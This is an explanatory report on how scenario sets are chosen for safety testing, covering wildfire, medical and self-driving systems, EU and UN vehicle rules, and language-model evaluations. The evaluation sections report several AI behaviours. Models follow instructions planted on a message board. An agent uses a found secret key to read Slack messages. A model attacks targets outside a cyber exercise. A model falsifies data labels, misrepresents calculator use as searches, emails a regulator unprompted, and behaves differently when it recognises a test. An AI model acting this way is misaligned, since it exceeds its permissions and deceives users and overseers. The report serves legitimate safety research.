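Hawkins and three co-authors applied AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires and sends alerts. Paterson and colleagues report that the safety argument focused on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. To control these hazards, the system has to perform well across all the features in its operating scenarios, such as forest, bare rock, coastline, haze and darkness.

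Suppose the satellite checks a million patches of ground a day and ten contain a fire. The requirements allow it to miss 5% of fires and raise a false alarm on one patch in 10,000. Even if it meets both, it can send about 100 false alerts a day and nine or ten real ones.

Suppose all 100 false alerts come from 10,000 coastal patches, where sunlight reflects off the water. The overall rate still meets the requirement, but the coastal rate is one in 100. Fire crews there may start to ignore the alerts, including real ones. Averages can similarly hide poor performance on subgroups of medical images, so developers need to apply the limit to each feature separately. They also need to test combinations, because haze over water may be harder than haze or water alone.

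### Who notices a mistake, and when?

The fields differ in how tightly their conditions are bounded, how far people shape the outcome and how soon a mistake comes to light:

| System | Conditions | People's part in the outcome | When a mistake becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Open streets | Usually small, apart from other road users and remote staff | A collision, at once; a near miss, perhaps never |
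| Retinal referral | A standard type of scan, but varied patients and devices | The optometrist and hospital decide what to do | A false alarm, at the hospital; missed disease, perhaps only when sight worsens |
| Prostate biopsy | Prepared slides, with differences between laboratories | The pathologist makes the diagnosis | A disagreement, during reporting; a missed cancer, perhaps years later |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | A few measurable variables | The pilot has seconds to respond | Usually within a minute |
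| Wildfire alerts | A known sensor over a varied landscape | Responders decide whether to act | Often within hours or days |

When a few numbers describe the conditions, as in collision avoidance, testers can list the combinations and look for gaps. A similar grid of slide colours and tumour sizes would be useful for the biopsy software, but it would leave out the pathologist who delays a stain to see what the software shows. Testing for that behaviour requires real pathologists working under normal time pressure, with some of the software's outputs wrong. A few driving scenarios also depend on how people work with the software, such as the one in which a remote worker failed to identify a school bus for a Waymo car.

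People tend to check some of a model's results more closely than others. A specialist will examine a patient whom the retinal system refers, but if the system wrongly finds no disease, the patient may go home without anyone checking. A hospital that learns only from the cases it follows up will therefore find false alarms much more readily than missed disease.

To find missed cases, staff have to recheck some of the negative results. If one in 200 is wrong, rechecking 600 at random gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, as long as the second reader can recognise the errors.

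## Can scenario sets be defined for general-purpose AI models?

Analysts can't begin by listing the conditions of use for a language model, as they would for a car. The retinal referral system always reads the same kind of scan, but a language model might explain a lease or repair a payroll program. Its users choose the task, often write the instructions and may connect it to tools such as email or a database. An agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps, also changes its surroundings as it works.

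York's researchers did not design AMLAS for general-purpose AI models. Paterson and colleagues note that they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as networks that classify images, rather than large language models. The definition of an operational scenario still fits general-purpose models, because a conversation is a sequence of events between a system and its user, but it is difficult to decide which conversations belong in the set.

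### Four ways to choose the scenarios

Developers have four main options, which they can combine:

| Approach | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the safety claim to one application | An airline's assistant answers questions about refunds | Customers who use it for something else |
| List misuse and failures from a threat model | A user asks for help with fraud, spread over several harmless-looking messages | Harms that nobody foresaw |
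| Sample real use | A new model continues 100,000 recent conversations | Rare failures and new kinds of use |
| Generate scenarios automatically | One model plays an employee who asks another to hide an accounting error | Situations the first model doesn't think of, or can't make believable |

An airline testing a customer-service assistant can build its scenario set much as a carmaker would, from the types of ticket, the reasons for a refund and the ways a customer might misread an answer. If the assistant can look up bookings but not change them, the airline can leave out scenarios in which the assistant cancels the wrong flight. But it still has to include a passenger asking whether it's safe to fly with chest pain, because customers can type anything.

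Past incidents are a good source of threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm, and how. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which an agent doing a browsing task can reach a simulated message board. The board contains instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older model GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

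OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. For models that work on a task for a long time, OpenAI recommends that evaluations also reflect the mix and length of real tasks, which requires data on how people use a model.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model was in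 use, they ran the same checks on real traffic.

The researchers compared the replay with OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. In the 13 cases where both methods could be used and a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the older tests seven times. For GPT-5.4, though, the replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, which was hard to beat because many rates barely changed.

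The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what people asked for seem to have mattered less, at least between successive models in one family.

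Calculator hacking also shows the main attraction of real conversations, which is that they can reveal behaviours nobody thought to test for. It was an unlisted scenario when it first appeared, with GPT-5.1, but Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so it is limited evidence of what else such an audit would find.

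The sample of 1.3 million conversations also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to train on their data. People may well choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, which the sample would then under-represent.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, predictions based on WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent tester could use WildChat to compare models roughly, but not to estimate a precise rate of misbehavior.

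### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's task is harder to replay, because the files and services it used may have changed since. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them, close to the 50% that perfect imitation would give.

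OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's runs, and 73 of Sol's on the same tasks, for behaviour that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret access key in its settings and used the key to read Slack messages. An analyst working from a threat model could easily have passed over this request as harmless.

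The monitor flagged neither model at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Even if the monitor never misses a case, the zero-failure bound allows a true rate of up to about one in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, an agent handling a million such tasks a day would take such actions in about 55 of them. OpenAI also considers the results more informative about use inside the company than about use by customers, who give the model different work.

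### Scenarios that a model writes and acts out

Generating scenarios automatically lets testers reach situations missing from the records. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this in four stages. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as a model acting to preserve itself. One model works out what the behaviour would look like, then writes scenarios that might provoke it. Next, a model plays the user and any tools in each scenario while the model under test responds. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

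Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models. They generated three suites of 100 runs for each model and behaviour, and reported the share of runs that scored at least 7. To check their tool, Bloom, they made ten altered models by instructing each to behave in a different unusual way, and hid those instructions from the models running and judging the tests. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the originals. The tenth had been told to promote itself, but the original did so about as often. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

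The rates still depend on which model acts out the scenarios. In one case, the altered model scored about six points higher than the original when one model played the user, but only one point higher when GPT-5 did. A Bloom rate therefore applies to one particular suite, not to real conversations.

Bloom measures a behaviour that researchers have already chosen. Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, explores more widely. Testers give an "auditor" model a short instruction, and the auditor generates a situation and adapts it as the model under test responds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, partly so that other companies will see the results as neutral.

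The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used its own version of Petri on GPT-6 Astra. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by submitting malicious code to an open-source project. After UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in two of 500 runs.

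One change to the instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30. If testers had recorded both versions as "a hard exercise with accidental internet access", they would have merged two very different results. Analysts can at least argue about which physical variables matter for a car, but the exact wording of an instruction to a language model can matter as much as anything else in the scenario, and the number of possible wordings has no obvious limit.

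### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a large sample of real conversations will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller test.

A language model's replies vary, so a prompt that produces a refusal today may produce a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that prompt $i$ produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, $p_i$. They can estimate it even when no harmful answer appears, because the model assigns a probability to each word it might write, and these give the probability of a particular harmful answer. They then convert each probability to a score:

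$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$$

A higher score means a riskier prompt. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that for the riskiest prompts, its logarithm often falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope $a$ is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability:

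$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds the first two values in this table. The line gives the other two:

| Riskiest prompt in | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Between the first two rows, $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 6.1 and then 4.1. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

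If 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues use their forecasts to estimate this combined chance as well as the risk from the worst single prompt.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts per substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

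The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. But a developer who wants to know whether a failure will occur once or a thousand times in billions of requests needs the relative error to be small.

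### When the forecast fails

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested prompts and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that carry the highest risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines both assumptions in detail. If one such kind makes up one prompt in a million and the developer tests 1,000, the line will probably describe only the other kinds, and the forecast may be far too low. An importance sampler that never reaches one group of failures has the same problem.

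Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and forecast how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. A forecast can therefore fail at only about eight times the size of the test, well below the scale of real use. Jones and colleagues had generated their prompts with a single model and a fixed set of instructions, which probably made the prompts more uniform than those of real users.

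Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. They did not test what happens when people invent new kinds of request or change their approach after seeing the model's replies. Because each line is based on only ten scores, chance differences between test sets also have a large effect.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test to the deployment. This cut the squared error by a factor of 60 in a password game and by a factor of 14 in a simple grid world. The training can still only account for a rare kind of input if the large collection includes it.

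*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the elicitation probability with fewer samples. The researchers use importance sampling: they make an unsafe version of the model, sample its replies and reweight them to match the original model. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 replies from the original model would probably contain no harmful answer. The method estimates the risk of a given prompt but doesn't tell developers which prompts people will write.

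### When the model recognises the test

A language model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, a recognition researchers call evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. A scenario can therefore be realistic in every respect that an analyst would list and still produce results that don't represent how the model behaves in actual use.

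A model may behave better because it expects a grader to read the transcript, or it may act carelessly because it concludes that the files and people in the scenario aren't real.

One measure is how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. These results come from Williams and colleagues and from OpenAI's system card. The groups used different monitors, so small differences mean little:

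| Model | Situation | Reasoning that mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 | Replayed conversations | 0.007% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

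Replayed conversations looked almost like real use to GPT-5.2. The later result for coding tasks is less reassuring because the rate was only 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result, unless the models often didn't mention it.

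A model may well have recognized that a scenario was a test. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model and reports that the model doesn't always express it. Anthropic also found that expressed evaluation awareness was significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

Researchers can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. It often recognized the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on awareness, while the rates in the table are a lower limit.

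In a task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

High rates are also hard to interpret. In UK AISI's cybersecurity exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had worked out that they were fake, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence about real networks. But UK AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that mentions a simulation during a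 test might therefore behave the same way on a real network.

### Making the test more realistic

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make Petri's scenarios harder to recognise as tests. The auditor drafted four versions of each step before taking it. A copy of the model under test criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and they repeated this once. The copy then picked the version that looked most like real use.

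The researchers ran 149 scenarios on each of four models. They showed each model one of its test transcripts beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time:

| Model | Test chosen, ordinary Petri | Test chosen, with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
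| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revisions improved every model's tests, but most of the transcripts remained easy to identify. The team also built DISH, which runs the model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code. On a set of coding scenarios, it raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. In other work on coding, Anthropic researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. This raised the average from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the models cheated, which is some evidence that the less realistic tests had not been badly misleading.

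Better wording has only a limited effect on how realistic a scenario seems. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* attributes much of the remaining lack of realism to the harmful nature of the scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations. For example, few real users find evidence of fraud and then order the model to stay quiet about it.

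Making scenarios more realistic can also remove the situation that testers wanted to study. In ordinary Petri tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it had evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody else to contact. The revised scenarios usually included someone it could contact, so it reported the problem to them instead. Its score for worrying behaviour fell, while the scores of the other three models rose.

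The lower score for GPT-5.5 may better predict its behavior on an ordinary working day, but it doesn't measure what the model would do on the rare day when nobody answers. Driving tests involve a similar choice between typical traffic and difficult cases, but a car's software is much less likely to conclude from a difficult case that the road isn't real.

### Does a safety case need a bounded use?

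Paterson and colleagues argue that safety claims make sense only for a particular system, role and environment. For example, an invented drug dose is harmless in a novel but may be fatal in a prescription. On this view, a developer can measure how often a general-purpose model invents facts, but can't say whether that rate is safe until someone specifies what people will use the answers for. The airline can specify this for its refund assistant, but a company that offers the same model to everyone can't specify every use.

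Williams and colleagues' approach suggests that developers can measure the context instead of specifying it. A large random sample of conversations includes the novel and the prescription in roughly their real proportions. Developers then have to collect enough conversations and recognise misbehaviour, but they don't have to predict every use. After release, they can continue by monitoring the model in service. OpenAI, for instance, now runs automated monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for customers. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest updating their forecasts as new prompts come in.

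These positions are closer than they seem, because a sample also limits the conditions a test covers. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled, and warn against assuming the forecasts will hold after a large jump in a model's capabilities. A carmaker can keep its cars off unlit roads, but a developer that defines its context by last month's conversations has no similar way to keep next month's users within it, and people are likely to try new things with a more capable model.

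An average over many uses can also hide dangerous errors in one of them, just as an average over medical images can hide poor performance on a subgroup. Developers could find frequent errors about drug doses by breaking the sample down by use, but they would then be back to assessing a bounded use.

Broad sampling and monitoring can support a claim about harms that are fairly common, limited in severity and similar to past ones. The forecasts for ChatGPT are good evidence of this, and no list of scenarios would have produced them. Sampling and monitoring give little support to a claim that a catastrophic failure will be rarer than one in a billion. A sample will not contain such a failure, forecasts of the tail are too unreliable at that scale, and monitoring may detect the failure only after the harm is done. Tests based on a threat model can show that the failure is possible, but if the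 AI model recognises tests, passing them is only weak evidence that the failure will not occur.

For those harms, the case for a bounded use is much stronger, but the boundary doesn't have to be a single application. Developers can limit what a model can reach and still let users choose the topic. UK AISI's exercises suggest that instructions alone are not enough to enforce such a limit, since Astra still attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs after clearer instructions had ruled out internet access. With no physical network connection, the scenario could not have occurred, and testers could have concentrated on whether the model had any other way out.

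## What do regulators require before and after release?

A company that releases a language model largely decides for itself how to limit the model's use, but a carmaker can't sell a self-driving vehicle in the European Union until an authority approves the design (type approval). As part of that approval, the authority judges whether the carmaker tested the right scenarios. The law can list the scenarios or let the carmaker choose them and defend the choice in a safety case.

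### Who chooses the scenarios?

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* is an example of the first approach. It applies to fully automated vehicles that drive within a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. An annex sets out traffic scenarios, with parameters that manufacturers and authorities must use.

Shared definitions make results easier to compare. For example, when a pedestrian crosses ahead of a car, the time to collision is the car's distance from the pedestrian's path divided by the car's speed. For any manufacturer's car travelling at 40 km/h, 30 metres from that path, the time to collision is 2.7 seconds.

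Besides providing the list, the maker must describe how it selected its scenarios, what methods it used and how uncertain the results are. The scenarios include critical ones, which the regulation defines broadly enough to cover unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability". But the car only has to handle critical scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable. If it fails to detect two people carrying a mirror across the road, the maker and the authority could disagree about whether that scenario was foreseeable.

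The second approach comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026, it adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. Japan's representative described the drafts as relying more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent human driver.

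China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves, whether or not a person has to be ready to take over. China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. The Chinese rules therefore combine the two approaches to some extent, as the EU rules do.

| Rules | Basis for choosing scenarios | Dates |
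|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A list with set parameters, plus the maker's own selection | In force since 15 September 2022; self-parking tests added on 24 March 2026 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The maker's safety case | Established on 24 June 2026; each country decides how to bring it into its own rules |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The maker's safety case | Still a draft; adoption possible at the end of January 2027 |
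| China's GB 44721:2026 | The UN draft, with more detailed national provisions | Published on 30 July 2026; applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |

In June, 12 parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for the UN global technical regulation, and three abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The vote did not put the rules into effect, because each country then starts its own process for incorporating some or all of the text, and can decline if it gives a reason (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

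Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to it, and it will fail if more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after its July report. No authority can approve a car under Regulation No. 185 until it enters into force.

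### Eight places to put an obstacle

The EU prescribes a list of tests for self-parking cars but leaves much to the maker. The European Commission set these tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the 2022 regulation. Under the earlier scheme, a maker could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The Commission wanted more tests in place before it allowed unlimited numbers of self-parking cars.

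In one test, the car is parking itself when testers put an object in its path. The car must detect the object, stop, and continue once the testers have removed it. They repeat the test, where it applies, with the object in eight places:

- in the middle of the car's path, at least one vehicle length from the parking space
- in the middle of the path, just behind a curve
- near the top of a downward ramp
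- on the flat area just after a downward ramp
- in the centre of a parking space
- near the bottom of an upward ramp
- on the flat area just after an upward ramp
- behind a curve on a ramp

These positions are well chosen, because a ramp or a curve can hide something low from a sensor. But the maker specifies the object, which the regulation calls the "smallest relevant object" and defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a car can detect a standing child but not a crawling toddler, its maker could specify an object the size of the standing child, and the car could pass in all eight positions.

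Other provisions make this problem more likely to be noticed. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, including those that cut in or cross. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing, and the maker must run any additional scenarios within the ODD that the authority requests. An authority that thought of the toddler could therefore demand a test, but the prescribed tests alone would not reveal the problem.

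### How an assessor checks the maker's choice

Under the UN rules, an assessor reviews the maker's safety case and can run confirmatory tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how to choose these tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the choice depends on what the system does, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider how the system works and which safety claims the maker has made. The tests can be run in a simulator if it can represent them, and they can cover conditions inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

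Suppose a maker claims that its car stops for pedestrians in rain of up to 10 mm per hour. An assessor could test the car at exactly 10 mm, where the claim is most likely to fail, and then at 12 mm to see whether the car detects that it has left its ODD. To decide whether a simulator can be used, the assessor can consult the maker's documentation, which must cover the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools under a late amendment described by GlobalAutoRegs.

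SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed describing the purpose of confirmatory testing as verifying the accuracy of the maker's own tests. GlobalAutoRegs notes an exception for road tests, which nobody can repeat precisely. Checking accuracy by random sampling takes many tests. If a maker has reported the wrong result for 1% of its scenarios, an assessor who reruns 20 at random has about an 18% chance of finding an error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 reruns. An assessor who can tell which scenarios are difficult will need fewer.

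Rerunning tests will not reveal a scenario that the maker left out. SAE International made a second proposal in April 2026 which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would have stated that an authority may identify scenarios missing from the maker's evidence, tell the maker about them and request further tests.

The working group did not accept this proposal. Its status report of 13 May, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three accepted proposals, all for minor changes. The later amendments to the global regulation did not add the idea either. It could still appear in the guidance that will accompany the rules, but that would not create a new obligation, because the guidance only explains existing ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest likely date for adopting the guidance.

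An authority could still choose a scenario missing from the set for a confirmatory test, and presumably withhold approval if the safety case didn't convince it. But the EU's self-parking rules give the authority a clearer power, because they require the maker to run the additional scenario. Even SAE's proposal was weaker than those rules, because it called for "agreed upon protocols" and for variations that the maker's test tools could handle. A scenario that the maker's simulator couldn't reproduce might have been left out of the evidence.

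### How each approach can fail

With a fixed list, an authority can compare two cars on the same test and doesn't have to work out what to test. But makers know the tests in advance. Driving models in Poh and colleagues' study scored several points higher in places their training drives had covered, so a maker could improve a car's results at a test site without making it much safer elsewhere. Authorities can limit this by changing the site or the position of the test object at short notice.

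Lists also go out of date. Balcombe (2020) argued in *Certification of AVs* that regulations could not feasibly define track tests for every combination of driving system and ODD, and that such tests would need continuous updating. The EU's rules, for example, covered self-parking from September 2022, but the dedicated tests took effect three and a half years later, when systems ready for large-scale production already existed. The rules also need explaining, and by 2025 *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, had reached a second addendum, on testing and the ODD.

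A scenario set chosen by the maker can fit the system much better. A robotaxi that never uses motorways doesn't need to show that it can join one, and the maker of a new kind of vehicle doesn't have to wait for someone to write a test for it. In comments on the UN draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supported the draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements (AAMVA, 2026).

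The assessor is at a disadvantage because the maker knows far more about its system. If the maker's engineers have noticed that the car often fails to detect people carrying large objects, they could leave such people out of the set and present 10,000 passed scenarios. A skilled assessor might ask what the pedestrians were carrying, but only if they knew of similar failures elsewhere. Most omissions are probably unintentional, but those are no easier to find.

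Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs suggests that assessors judge coverage by the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. None of these is enough alone, according to a footnote. The guidance also encourages makers to explain which scenarios they chose, and how many, for tests of how the car falls back to a safe state. But the Commission's revision removed references to statistical methods for judging sample size, so an assessor who considers a set too small has less guidance to cite.

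The two approaches fail in different ways, so there is a good case for combining them. A short common list would make systems comparable, and each maker's own set would cover scenarios particular to its system. The authority would also need the power to demand tests of scenarios that are in neither the list nor the set. It could use that power better if it knew what had gone wrong for other makers. A UN task force on exchanging information about scenarios has its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to an agenda summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

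### A new scenario after release

Suppose the carmaker's test scenarios don't include a child who steps out at a crossing and then runs back. After release, one of its cars encounters this situation, brakes hard and stops just short of the child.

Someone first has to notice a problem. Under the 2022 EU rules, the car must record each start of emergency operation, with the reason, time, position and software version. It must also record collisions, system failures, requests to a remote operator and fallback stops, so the child's case would leave a clear record.

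Other cases would leave no record. If the car fails to detect two people carrying a mirror and they jump out of the way, nothing triggers emergency operation and there is no collision to record. A car that illegally passes a school bus may not produce a record either, and cameras on the buses revealed many of the violations by Waymo's cars. The European Commission's definition of in-service monitoring includes data from other sources as well as the maker's own, which is sensible because a car can't reliably report what it failed to detect.

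Makers can also search recordings for near misses. In October 2026, the Commission presented tests of two warning measures on data from a large study of human drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. These results are useful, but normal driving is so common that false alarms would be a problem. With an AUC of 0.88, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes could also flag 20% of normal driving. In a million short recordings with ten crashes, that threshold would catch eight crashes and wrongly flag about 200,000 other recordings. Both measures also depend on the car being close to something, so neither would flag a car that passed a school bus with no child nearby.

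The maker then has to report the event. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report critical and significant occurrences. Whether a near miss qualifies depends on the definitions, which need revision. In October 2026, the United Kingdom listed "critical occurrence" among the terms to correct because the definition was logically inconsistent. The Commission proposed classes of occurrence with objective, measurable criteria.

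The maker then has to find the cause. In the child's case, engineers would check when the car detected the child, what path it predicted and when it braked. This is harder if a single AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to choosing the steering, because there may be no separate prediction to inspect. Japan raised this concern with the UN working group in October and proposed considering whether such systems need separate requirements.

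Once the engineers understand the event, they can write a functional scenario in which a pedestrian turns back, then vary when the pedestrian turns, the walking speed and the distance to the car. They should also look for similar scenarios, such as a cyclist who stops halfway or an adult who returns for a dropped bag. Otherwise, they may fix the system's response to one sequence of events but leave the underlying fault in place. The EU rules require makers to have processes for managing safety over the system's lifetime, and mention "new traffic scenarios" as one reason.

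The UN text seems less explicit about how reporting leads to repair. The Commission's October proposals included "explicit feedback loops" from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval, which suggests that the adopted text does not spell them out. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April the Commission had also deleted the word "expected" from the draft guidance on the link between monitoring, analysis and updates, to avoid implying an obligation. The working group has three more years to develop the rules, so these provisions may become stronger.

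Finally, the maker has to retest the system and install the update. A paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version of the system that needs validating, verifying and assessing again. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises an October presentation by the Netherlands, in which regulators would supervise how a company manages its AI instead of approving each model update again.

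The Dutch idea could get fixes into cars sooner, and slow approval keeps cars with a known fault on the road. But good company processes are not direct evidence that retraining had no side effects. If an authority stops approving updates individually, it should at least see the results of rerunning the whole scenario set, including tests that the maker didn't use during development.

### Protecting people until the update arrives

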